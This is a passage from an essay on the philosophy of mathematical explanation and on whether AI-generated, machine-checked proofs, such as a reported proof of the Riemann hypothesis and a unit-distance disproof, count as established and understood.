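Steiner and Lange look for explanation in the proof, while other philosophers begin with the reader. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues describe one such approach in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*. The approach, associated with Jeremy Avigad and developed by Delarivière, Frans and Van Kerkhove in 2017, equates understanding something with having certain abilities related to it. Someone who understands a proof can summarize it, find its main idea, adapt it to a new problem and say where it would fail, and a colleague can ask about each of these.

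| Ability | A question about the calculator proof | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize | How does it go? | Write the digits with equal steps, add up, and take out the factor 1221 |
| Find the main idea | What does it depend on? | The equal steps |
| Adapt | What if you type a line forwards twice, as in 123123? | The number is 1001 times 123, so 7, 11 and 13 divide it, but 37 doesn't |
| Say where it breaks | Which digits would spoil it? | Any with unequal steps, such as 1, 2 and 4 |

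The bottom two rows are the better tests because the examiner can choose a variation that isn't in the paper and check the answer with arithmetic. A person can answer the top two by memorizing a summary or repeating the main idea, which the abstract often states. The examiner should ask all four questions in conversation, since a language model could supply good written answers.

For a research proof, the examiner may not know the answers either, but Lean can help check some of them. If someone claims that an argument depends on a certain hypothesis, a colleague can delete the hypothesis from the Lean file and see which lines fail. This shows only that the proof as written uses the hypothesis, since the theorem might be true without it. But a person who can predict which lines will fail, and why, knows the argument well.

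The philosophical accounts in the previous section are harder to use in this way. Whether a proof relies on a characterizing property or belongs to Kitcher's best collection of patterns doesn't depend on who reads it. Readers may feel insight, but nobody else can inspect that feeling, and people also have it about proofs that turn out to be wrong.

### Do mathematicians agree on which proofs explain?

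The philosophers' examples rely heavily on readers sharing the philosophers' judgments. Inglis and Aberdein tested whether mathematicians share such judgments. In their 2015 study, 255 mathematicians each thought of a proof they had recently read and rated how well 80 adjectives described it. Proofs rated as explanatory also tended to be rated as useful, precise and not intricate. In their 2016 study, 112 mathematicians rated the same proof on 20 adjectives and disagreed considerably. "Explanatory" was not one of the 20, so their disagreement is only indirect evidence about explanation.

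Mejía Ramos and colleagues tested it directly in 2021, asking for comparisons because people are better at saying which of two rooms is hotter than at guessing a temperature. They took nine arguments for one simple fact, that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Sixteen mathematicians at the University of Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University each saw 20 pairs and chose the argument in each pair that better explained why the fact holds. The researchers fitted a score β to each argument from the 760 choices, so that the probability of argument i beating argument j is

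e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

| Argument | How it goes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Rearranges and factors the equation, in prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factorization | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Replaces x with y + 1 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Supposes there is a third solution and derives 1 = 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that no other x satisfies the equation | 0.56 |
| Two-column | Same as Elementary, with every step listed | −0.18 |
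| Taylor series | Expands the function as a series | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube into a box | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Finds the roots approximately by computer | −2.70 |

Agreement was very high. When the researchers repeatedly split the mathematicians into two random halves and scored the arguments separately for each half, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.947. This measures agreement between groups, so individuals could still disagree about a particular pair of arguments. The study also covered only one school-level fact, and the researchers suggest that agreement might be lower for specialized proofs.

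Some of the scores fit poorly with what philosophers have claimed. The proof by contradiction scored much higher than the picture, although many philosophers since antiquity have held that proofs by contradiction don't explain, and pictures are a favorite example of proofs that do. The mathematicians also made consistent choices, even though little about this equation is striking. Lange had predicted that it makes no sense to ask why a result holds if nothing about it is striking.

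The most useful comparison for machine-written proofs is between Elementary and Two-column, which contain the same argument. By the formula, mathematicians would prefer Elementary to Two-column about 85% of the time, although they had been told to ignore how an audience might receive the proofs. The researchers suspect that the extra detail in Two-column got in the way. Educational psychologists have found the same effect in teaching, where guidance that helps beginners can hinder experts. If extra detail is the reason, the problem is extreme in a formal proof, which can't skip anything.

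The sceptics also claimed that mathematicians rarely describe themselves as explaining anything. A 2019 study, summarized by Mejía Ramos and colleagues, tested this by searching all the papers uploaded to a large preprint server between January and August 2009. It found that mathematicians used explanatory language about their work, but about half as often as physicists. Both the sceptics and Steiner, who thought mathematicians used such language routinely, seem to have exaggerated.

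### Long proofs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes an account of explanation by Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos. They think an explanatory proof is likely to direct attention to the important part, organize the information into a coherent whole and avoid overloading working memory, which can hold only a few things at once. On this account, a proof of 17 million lines would seem far too long to be explanatory.

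A long proof can still be explanatory. Once readers have understood a lemma, they can use it as a single step and forget how its proof went. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes well over a hundred pages and relies on much earlier work, yet a specialist can summarize the plan in a sentence: a counterexample would produce an elliptic curve that, by one theorem, can't have a property called modularity and, by another, must have it. The plan for the four-color theorem is to show that every map contains at least one arrangement from a finite list, and that no arrangement on the list can occur in a smallest map that needs five colors. A reader can understand why this would prove the theorem but still have to rely on the computer to rule out the arrangements.

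Even an exhaustive check can be easy to understand if readers know why there are so few cases. Macbeth's (2025) slides, *Proofs and the tools they use*, compare AI-written Lean proofs with her own versions. For one contest problem about whole numbers, her summary is that the equation forces y² to be at most 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and then one checks the cases. There are 45 cases, and a reader of the summary doesn't need to see them all. In another AI-written solution, she found that much of the code was irrelevant.

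Macbeth also quotes a nightmare that Alex Kontorovich described in 2023, in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million incomprehensible lines and mathematicians spend their lives trying to understand them. Alpöge's proof was 17 times as long, but the shortest of the later versions is less than half a percent of that length, so most of the code had nothing to do with why the hypothesis is true. The remaining lines may still not contain a plan that fits in a sentence.

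Some theorems may have no explanatory proof. Lange's example of a fact without an explanation is that the digits 1828 appear twice in a row near the start of the decimal expansion of e, 2.718281828. Anyone can prove this by calculating the digits, but mathematicians regard it as a coincidence. A harder case is Morley's theorem, which says that if you divide each angle of any triangle into three equal parts, neighboring dividing lines meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The theorem has many proofs, but in Lange's view none of them explains it. Few number theorists would expect the Riemann hypothesis to be a coincidence like the repeated digits of e, but like Morley's theorem, it could be proved and still lack an explanation for a long time.

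Explanation can also come from something other than a proof. D'Alessandro argues in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* that philosophers have concentrated too much on proofs, and gives the example of Galois theory, which explains why some polynomial equations can be solved by a formula and others can't. A new theory might likewise explain the Riemann hypothesis without following Alpöge's argument.

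### Who is the explanation for?

In *Mathematical Explanations*, Joseph Halpern (2024) asks why 4373 is the sum of two squares. One answer is that it equals 62² + 23². Many mathematicians would learn more from hearing that 4373 is a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, because every such prime is the sum of two squares. Someone who doesn't know this theorem would learn more from the first answer.

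Philosophers usually represent what a person knows by the set of possibilities they can't rule out. Mathematical truths hold in every possibility, so under this method everyone already knows all of them and nobody could learn anything from a mathematical explanation. Halpern therefore needs a definition that allows for people who don't know all of mathematics.

Balacheff (2014), in *Bridging knowing and proving in mathematics*, reports that mathematicians, teachers and learners respond very differently to the same proofs, and thinks they may find it even harder to agree on whether a proof explains than on whether it is rigorous. Some preferences seem to be widely shared, however. Johnson, Johnston and colleagues found that people in general prefer "9 ÷ 3 = 3 because 3 × 3 = 9" to "3 × 3 = 9 because 9 ÷ 3 = 3", which suggests that people expect explanations to run in a particular order even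 in simple arithmetic.

Wilhelm leaves the audience out of his account because he holds that people's judgments about explanation rest on an objective relation between proofs. Lange gives the audience a limited role. He argues that beings who noticed different features of a theorem would rightly look for different explanations, but that a proof doesn't become explanatory just because it strikes someone that way. The calculator numbers fit Lange's middle position. The divisibility depends on equal steps for everyone, but a ten-year-old who can't yet use letters for numbers will get nothing from 1221(91a + 10d) and may be delighted to find that 123 + 321 is 444. Someone who says that a proof explains its theorem should therefore also say who could follow the explanation. For a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that might at first be a few dozen specialists.

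## Is a theorem established if nobody understands its proof?

In 1976 mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a solution to a famous problem that no person could check in full. To prove that four colors are enough for any map, Appel and Haken had run a computer for more than a month to rule out nearly two thousand arrangements of regions. Gamburd recalls that Haken told a congress in Helsinki two years later that the computer could also print the full proof, but asked "who wanted to see" its perhaps 30,000 pages.

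### The four-color debate

Philosophers call knowledge empirical if its justification depends on experience, as in physics, and a priori if it depends on reasoning alone. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-color theorem had made mathematical knowledge partly empirical. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, pick out the premise he relied on, which is the second one here:

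1. No mathematician has read and grasped a complete proof of the theorem.
2. People therefore believe it because they believe that carefully written programs reliably output true claims.
3. Only experience can show that programs are reliable, as with any scientific instrument.
4. So people know the theorem empirically.

Tymoczko thought that anyone who accepted the four-color theorem had changed what counts as a proof, though he didn't conclude that the theorem was doubtful. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that nothing had changed, because readers of many traditional proofs also rely on someone having done the calculations correctly.

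Tyler Burge rejected the second premise in 1998. Suppose a mathematician uses a lemma she remembers proving that morning. She doesn't test her memory first or list its reliability as a premise in her paper. Burge held that she is entitled to trust her memory unless she has a reason not to, and that her theorem is still a priori. Trusting a thermometer is different because it goes beyond reasoning. He thought Appel and Haken's computer was more like memory. It carried out their reasoning, and they understood the program well enough to say, at any moment, which arrangement it was checking and how. A malfunction would have undermined their knowledge, but they didn't need evidence that the computer was working correctly before they could know the theorem.

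The comparison with memory is imperfect because people can test a computer without relying on that computer, and with a new program they usually should. Nobody can test their memory without relying on it, which is a good reason to let people trust it by default. Still, Burge and Tymoczko agreed that people knew the theorem, and differed only over what kind of knowledge it was.

### Proof as a social process

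Also in 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in print against using machines to prove that programs are correct. They said that a proof on paper doesn't make anyone confident by itself. Mathematicians become confident in a proof as they read it, explain it to each other, simplify it, and use the result in their own work, where a mistake would eventually cause trouble. They thought nobody would do this with thousands of lines of machine-made logic, so such proofs could never earn the same trust.

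In one of their examples, an American and a Japanese team announced contradictory results in topology. The teams exchanged proofs, and each had every reason to find a mistake in the other's, but neither could. There was no progress until a third group produced a new proof that agreed with the Americans. The example shows how much mathematicians rely on each other, but also that motivated experts can miss the mistake in a wrong proof.

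The abc conjecture is a harder case for their view. It concerns two positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor, their sum c, and the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30. The conjecture is that c is rarely much larger than this product. More exactly, for any exponent greater than 1, c exceeds the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

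In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof of the abc conjecture in four papers totaling about 500 pages, using a theory he had developed himself. Few people could follow it. In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing it with him and concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, had no valid proof. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021; he was its chief editor but took no part in handling them. A small group of mathematicians accepts the proof, but most number theorists still regard the conjecture as open.

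The abc proof has an author who says he understands it, colleagues who lecture on it, and a journal's approval, all of which the proof of the Riemann hypothesis lacks. But it has not been formalized, and the dispute is about whether one step follows from what comes before, which is the kind of question a kernel can settle. De Millo and his colleagues were therefore wrong to suppose that only a community's reading can establish correctness, though they were right that a proof nobody works through won't be simplified, taught or used, however certain people are that it is correct.

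### Opaque provers and transparent checkers

Duede and Davey extend Burge's argument to AI. They agree that nobody can know a theorem a priori just because a language model labels it true. Suppose a neural network has sorted thousands of maps, without a mistake, into those that need at most four colors and those that need more. If it then classified all of Appel and Haken's cases as four-colorable, people would have strong evidence for the four-color theorem. But they couldn't say that the network had done their reasoning for them, because nobody knows what procedure it follows. Burge said the same about a human genius whose explanations nobody can follow.

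An opaque source doesn't matter if people can check its output. Duede and Davey give the example of the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a certain grid with no three in a line. A language model wrote programs that found 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496, and mathematicians verified the answer. Levent Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed, seems similar. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the problem to him, told Fortune (2026) that one can check that it's correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

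For proofs that are too long to check by hand, Duede and Davey argue as follows:

1. If a program carries out reasoning that people understand and could in principle do themselves, they may believe its output a priori unless they have a reason for doubt.
2. A proof checker can be such a program, even when an opaque model produced the proof. At any moment someone could say, for instance, that it is now checking inference 15,435.
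3. The checker has accepted a proof of the theorem.
4. So people know a priori that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true.

The second premise is plausible for a kernel, which is small and applies fixed rules, although most mathematicians who use Lean have never read its code. Yu and Jia (2025) add in *Truth Without Comprehension* that a checker depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor, each too complex for any user to audit. Duede and Davey can reply that people don't have to audit these things without a reason to doubt them.

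People did have reasons to doubt the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's manual tells users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as if they might be malicious, so nobody was entitled to trust the first successful run by default. The Lean community removed the doubts by running several checkers on different machines, which looks much like testing an instrument, as Tymoczko would have predicted. Duede and Davey accept that people need tests to establish that a machine can do their reasoning, but say that the grounds for the theorem are still the mathematics the machine went through. They may be right, but a mathematician deciding whether to rely on the result will reach the same answer on either view.

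### Can a language model justify a theorem?

Tanswell and Berg conclude in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that a proof from a language model can never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes.

One of their premises is that reliability alone doesn't make a justification mathematical. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard way to check whether a large number n is prime, does some quick arithmetic with n and a smaller number called the base. A prime passes for every base, while an odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of them. The chance that a composite number passes for 50 randomly chosen bases is therefore less than one in 10³⁰. Referees make mistakes far more often than that, yet mathematicians don't count passing the test as a proof that n is prime. They do accept the classification of finite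 simple groups, even though its proof runs to thousands of pages and the people who worked on it believe it contains many small errors.

Another premise comes from a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Any finite record of correct answers fits more than one rule. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 might be following a rule that matches addition for those numbers and gives 5 for anything larger. Tanswell and Berg argue that people can't be sure a language model has the same concepts as mathematicians, since it may match them in every case so far and differ in the next. They don't think human checking solves this, because a model's proof is harder to check than a person's, and they don't think formalization solves it either.

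The argument works well against proofs in prose, where a reader has to assume that the model's "prime" or "smooth" means the usual thing. It is much weaker against a formal proof, because the kernel uses Mathlib's definition of a prime, not the model's own concept. A model with a deviant concept would produce terms that the kernel rejects. The concern still applies if the model also wrote the formal statement, but people had written and examined Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof. Kripke's puzzle also applies to human mathematicians. Their years of correcting each other give them an advantage, but only one of degree.

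### Tao's rule of thumb

Terence Tao accepts formal checking, but he considers even a formally verified proof "incomplete" if nobody can properly explain it. He describes five stages in solving a problem: someone finds a proof, it is verified, someone writes it up clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and it becomes part of the standard theory, often with a better proof than the original. He regards the last stage as the most valuable. He thinks a result should not appear in print unless its authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, correct and properly attributed.

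Appel and Haken passed this test, because they could explain their whole strategy and say what they had left to the computer. Alpöge did not pass it on 20 November. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he understood, but then Claude "far outpaced" him. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense."

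"Incomplete" is an odd word for a proof in which a kernel has found no missing step. If Alpöge learns the argument well enough to lecture on it next spring, his proof will have become complete without a line changing. This makes sense only if "complete" describes the work that mathematicians have to do on a proof, as Tao's five stages suggest, and not the logic. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying of the Riemann proof, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." That complaint is about the later stages, and he could make it even if he were certain that the hypothesis is true.

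The rule also depends on an audience that asks unexpected questions, since a speaker could rehearse a talk that a model had written.

### Human understandability as an axiom

Yu and Jia want understandability to be a formal condition on proofs. They call it a meta-axiom, because it is about proofs and not about numbers or sets. Let P be a complete proof and a anyone, or anything, that has to check it. Write Φ(P) for a simplified version of P that costs at most c to check and differs in meaning from P by at most d. The condition is that for every P and every a there are values of c and d such that

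Verify(a, Φ(P)) = true, with c ≤ β(a) and d ≤ δ(a).

Here β(a) is the most time or effort that a can put into checking, and δ(a) is the largest loss of meaning that a will tolerate.

Yu and Jia's example is a theorem about coloring whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same color. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The computer proof of the impossibility is about 200 terabytes. Yu and Jia suggest that a reader could receive a summary of the main contradiction, with short codes in place of the parts that machines have checked. The codes would let anyone confirm that nobody had altered the omitted parts.

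The proposal depends on the number d, and Yu and Jia admit there is no standard way to measure how much meaning a summary loses. One sentence is enough for a reader who tolerates a large loss, while a reader who tolerates none needs the full 200 terabytes. The condition also allows a to be a kernel or a piece of hardware, and a person could satisfy it by checking a fragment without learning why the theorem is true. Yu and Jia concede that some proofs may have no version that is both short enough and faithful enough, in which case mathematics would divide into a part people can understand and a part they can't. So the condition is better read as a goal for designers of proof software than as a test of whether a theorem is established.

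### Should acceptance wait for an explanation?

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. The medalists also feared that mass-producing true-or-false claims could destroy fertile ground for new ideas, according to El Espectador's *La carta con la que reconocidos matemáticos advierten sobre los riesgos*. The European Mathematical Society had been more positive the day before. Its *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone and joined in "admiration and celebration", but objected that outsiders couldn't use the model.

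Gamburd discusses the declaration in his essay of 20 September and responds to its concern by asking the mathematical community not to publish, reward or build on a statement until a human being has understood its proof and can show the next person why it works. He distinguishes a demonstration, which shows someone that a statement is true, from a certificate, which makes the statement certain without showing anyone that it is true. If people believe a certified statement they can't comprehend, they hold it on authority, as medieval Christians held articles of faith. Gamburd calls such a statement "revealed" and thinks mathematics should contain none. A machine can't introduce one by itself, because a statement enters mathematics only when journals publish it, prizes reward it and other mathematicians build on it.

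He anticipates the objection that mathematicians already use results they have never checked. In his view, they are relying on a demonstration that exists in ordinary mathematical language and that anyone with the training could ask to see. A proof that nobody can read does not give them that option.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that people accept a formally checked theorem on authority. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check of the Riemann proof, using checkers that Anthropic doesn't control, and dozens of people did. But they can't learn from the computer why the theorem is true. Unreadable proofs may also soon become readable. At one line a minute, Alpöge's original code would take about 160 working years to read. The 76,000-line version that followed within a week would take less than nine months.

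In *Proofs and Prompts*, dated 18 September, M. Levent Doğan raised another challenge, asking why we should suppose that AI can prove theorems but can't explain them. If models that find proofs will soon explain them too, there is little reason to worry about mathematics filling up with results that nobody understands. Gamburd replies that he makes no such assumption in his essay and asks only that the proof be explained, by a person or an AI, before the theorem is accepted.

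The answer is logically sound, but how much his proposal would hold mathematicians back depends on Doğan's question. Waiting weeks for a good explanation would be only a short delay, but waiting decades would long prevent mathematicians from building on something they have excellent reason to believe. The evidence so far is mixed. Gamburd points out that companies train models on the checker's verdict, which doesn't depend on whether a proof is readable. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI systems tend to rebuild arguments from foundations where people would cite a known shortcut. Of the groups of results cited only in AI proofs, 76.9% contained results that depended on one another, compared with 29.5% of the groups cited only by people, so readers of AI proofs have more connections to keep track of. But readers can learn to expect this pattern, and later models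 may not show it.

Weatherall and Wolfson grant that an AI system could write textbooks, record lectures and answer questions about its own theorems, but they insist that this is no substitute for a person reasoning about the mathematics. On this view, even if Doğan is right about what AI can do, Gamburd's condition would not be met until somebody had learned from the explanation.

### True, known and absorbed

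People who ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is now "established" may be asking whether it is true, whether anyone knows it is true, or whether mathematicians have absorbed it into their subject. A theorem can be true for centuries before anyone knows it, and then known for years before mathematicians absorb it. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no general formula using only roots and arithmetic solves equations of the fifth degree. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) contrasts his proof with the later theory of Évariste Galois, which did far more for mathematical understanding.

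None of the positions in this debate implies that the Riemann hypothesis is false. The remarks that sound most like a denial are usually about whether mathematicians have absorbed the proof. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng as saying that she doesn't think the AI-generated "proof" is maths. She compares it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, which implies that the proof does reach its result.

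The disagreements matter in practice because many papers assume the Riemann hypothesis or a generalization of it. The Miller–Rabin primality test is a simple example. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that the test can be made certain if the hypothesis holds for all Dirichlet L-functions, and Eric Bach later worked out how many bases are needed. If this generalized hypothesis is true, every composite n fails the test for some base below 2(log n)², where log is the natural logarithm. A 100-digit number is then prime if it passes for every base up to about 106,000. Alpöge's library contains a proof of the generalized hypothesis, and the checks covered it.

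Has anyone now proved that such a number is prime? None of these authors discusses the example, so the right-hand column is an inference from what they say elsewhere.

| Position | The Riemann hypothesis | The 100-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Tymoczko | Known, but empirically | Known empirically to be prime |
| Duede and Davey | Known a priori, through the checkers | Known a priori to be prime |
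| De Millo, Lipton and Perlis | Not known until people have worked through the proof | Prime if the hypothesis holds |
| Tanswell and Berg | Well supported, but without mathematical justification | Almost certainly prime, but not proved to be |
| Tao | Verified, but with an incomplete proof | Safe to believe, but the proof is incomplete too |
| Yu and Jia | Acceptable to a reader who can check a faithful summary | The same |
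| Gamburd | Certified, but not yet to be accepted | Prime if the hypothesis holds, until someone can explain why it does |

Mathematicians can prove that a 100-digit number is prime without the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but many theorems that assume the hypothesis have no other known proof. They can avoid most of the dispute over these theorems by keeping the assumption in the statement and adding that Lean has accepted a proof of the hypothesis. "If the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, then n is prime" is a theorem with a proof that people understand, and every position in the table allows it. Readers who trust the checkers can then conclude that n is prime.

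Some results remain conditional whatever anyone thinks of machine proofs. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats every six digits, the longest possible period for 7. Emil Artin's conjecture implies that for infinitely many primes p, the expansion of 1/p has the longest possible period, p − 1. Christopher Hooley proved this in 1967 assuming a version of the Riemann hypothesis for certain number fields. Alpöge's library doesn't cover that version, so Hooley's theorem is still conditional.

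## How do people turn a machine's proof into one they understand?

When Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he said he intended to understand the argument and "to write it properly", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. This work, called explication, involves a person writing an account of what a result means, how the argument runs and why it works. Someone has to find the main idea, separate what is new from what specialists already knew, remove unnecessary steps and work out how widely the method applies.

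In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) rewrote the argument for a famous AI result so that people could understand it. An OpenAI model had found the original argument in May.

### From a checked proof to a textbook

The unit-distance disproof has already been through most of the five stages that Tao distinguishes in solving a problem.

| Stage | The unit-distance disproof |
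|---|---|
| Generation | An internal OpenAI model produced a proof in a single run |
| Verification | Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI checked it, then outside specialists did |
| Exposition | People revised the text with OpenAI's Codex, and nine mathematicians then wrote their own version |
| Acceptance | Follow-up work began within days |
| Absorption into the standard theory | Too early to say |

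Tao says mathematicians have only ever made the first stage an explicit goal. He expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can verify them, and to produce verified proofs faster than anyone can make them readable. He calls this "proof indigestion".

He also warns that a proof can be too slickly written. When a person writes a paper, the hard parts usually leave traces that help the reader see where to slow down, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph clearly rewritten several times. Tao reproduces a page from his copy of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered with frustrated notes he made when he was young, and says that struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. A model that removes typos and clumsy phrases may also remove these traces, making the difficult steps look as easy as the routine ones.

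### Rewriting the unit-distance disproof

The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős put the points in a square grid. Eight of the steps from one grid point to another have length √5, such as (1, 2) and (2, −1). Sixteen have length √65, and 32 have length √1105. If you choose one of these lengths and shrink the grid until it becomes 1, every step of that length joins points one unit apart. Since 65 is 5 × 13 and 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, each further prime of the right kind doubles the number of steps. But the primes keep getting larger and the grid has to grow with them, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that for any fixed ε above 0 there are fewer than n¹⁺ᵋ pairs once n is large enough.

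OpenAI's model disproved this by keeping the primes small and enlarging the number system. Grid points correspond to complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. 5 is no longer prime there, because (2 + i)(2 − i) = 5. In larger systems one ordinary prime can break into a million factors, and every pair of factors gives another choice like the one that doubles the steps in the grid. Larger systems usually have drawbacks that cancel the gain. The model limited these drawbacks with class field towers, infinite sequences of number systems that Golod and Shafarevich showed how to build in the 1960s.

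Alon and colleagues organized the proof around two lemmas. A number in one of these systems has f complex coordinates, so it is a point in a space of many dimensions, and keeping only one coordinate puts it in the plane. The first lemma compares two counts:

number of points ≤ (9R²/δ²)ᶠ
2 × number of unit distances ≥ (πuR²/4vδ²)ᶠ

R is the size of the region that supplies the points, δ is a lower bound on the distance between them, and v measures how stretched their arrangement is. There are at least uᶠ steps in which every coordinate has length 1. The second bracket is larger than the first whenever u > 36v/π. If u, v and δ then stay fixed while f grows, the number of unit distances exceeds a fixed power, greater than 1, of the number of points.

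The second lemma supplies the steps. If a prime breaks into f pairs of factors and each factor is allowed up to k times, there are (k + 1)ᶠ combinations. Not all of them correspond to numbers in the system, but they fall into a limited number of classes, and dividing one member of a class by another does give one. The largest class therefore yields many steps of the right length. Since k can be arbitrarily large, so can u.

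The model's proof was harder than the human version. It used many ordinary primes, each once, and had to balance their number against the growing penalty from the number systems. After reading it, Will Sawin noticed that one prime, used many times, would be enough, and the human version uses the prime 101. Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower. The authors also found that a stronger result about towers was already in print, which made part of the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle".

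They also traced other ideas to earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument on a different problem, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had published the towers. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, objects that OpenAI's paper did not properly reference such work. She says that readers would assume a human author who omitted it didn't know it, but that a model is in some sense familiar with all of it.

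The paper also restores some of the friction that Tao values, because its authors say where they would have gone wrong, which shows readers which step took courage. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of bounded size. He had thought of using growing ones but found them "very scary" to work with. Sawin explains why the natural first attempt fails. If you fix one larger number system and let the primes grow, as Erdős did, you get his bound again whichever system you choose, which gives no hint that a sequence of systems would help.

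The simpler proof has to take k to be about 7.6 × 10¹⁷, which gives an exponent only slightly above 1, about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The number of points would need some 5 × 10³⁶ digits before that excess doubled the count of unit distances. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raised the exponent to 1.014114, so the doubling comes at around 2 × 10²¹ points, ignoring constant factors. It uses a smaller count of classes, allows a wider choice of point arrangements, and lets the small primes break into slightly fewer factors than the maximum. The best known upper limit for the exponent is 4/3, so the excess over 1 is now within a factor of 24 of the largest possible.

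Sawin's paper is about as long as OpenAI's and longer than the joint one, so the joint paper is a better starting point for a reader who wants the main idea. Sawin's explicit version is easier to build on. He says a computer search for better parameters might improve his bound, and by June *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) had taken up that search. In the joint paper, he also looks at two related problems, the number of different distances among n points and unit distances in three dimensions. He finds serious obstacles to using the method on either, because each helpful prime contributes much less in those problems.

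Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, gives "a moderated yes" on whether people learned something from the disproof. It shows that deep number theory is more relevant to such questions than geometers suspected, but it doesn't introduce a powerful new geometric tool, which a proof of the conjecture probably would have done. The group had some advantages that others will lack. The finished argument is only a few pages long for a reader who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory, and Wang thinks people would have been less willing to check a longer one.

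### What Scholze learned from formalizing a proof

Even a correct proof written by a person can puzzle its author. In 2019 Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen proved a theorem about liquid vector spaces, part of their plan to rebuild the foundations of analysis. Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem, but he doubted that anyone else had dared to check the details. In December 2020, on Kevin Buzzard's blog, he challenged people to formalize it, a project that became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. A team led by Johan Commelin checked the most doubtful part in Lean by the end of May 2021 and finished the whole theorem in July 2022.

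Scholze wrote in June 2021 that when he issued the challenge, he had not understood why the argument worked, and in particular why it had to leave the real numbers for a more complicated system of series. He saw the reason while the team was formalizing Gordan's lemma, a standard result they needed, whose proof uses the geometry of convex shapes. A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The original problem involved non-convex shapes, such as the star formed by the points (x, y) with √|x| + √|y| ≤ 1. The star's sides curve inward, so it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them. Scholze realized that his proof replaced this problem with a convex one over the integers.

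He learned this from people rather than from Lean, because they had to write each step themselves and kept asking him what the steps were for. Commelin also found that a simpler construction could replace one of the heavier ingredients. When a model writes the Lean code, the kernel's check is just as reliable, but nobody has had the chance to notice such things, so people have to go back and look for them.

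### Shortening the Riemann proof

In interviews recorded before Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians described how they would feel about a verified but incomprehensible proof of the Riemann hypothesis. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* reports that Daniel Litt, who also worked on the unit-distance paper, distinguished between a proof people don't understand because nobody has explained it well and one so complicated that a lifetime would not be enough to read it. He expected many mathematicians to work on a proof of the first kind, with help from AI.

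Alpöge's 17 million lines looked at first like the second kind. Only one of the files contained comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Volunteers started a project called rh-trim to map and shrink the code. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it and that most of the rest builds tools Mathlib lacked, so they couldn't simply delete the rest. Removing everything the main theorems never use saved at most about 8%, and the volunteers never got the reduced version to compile.

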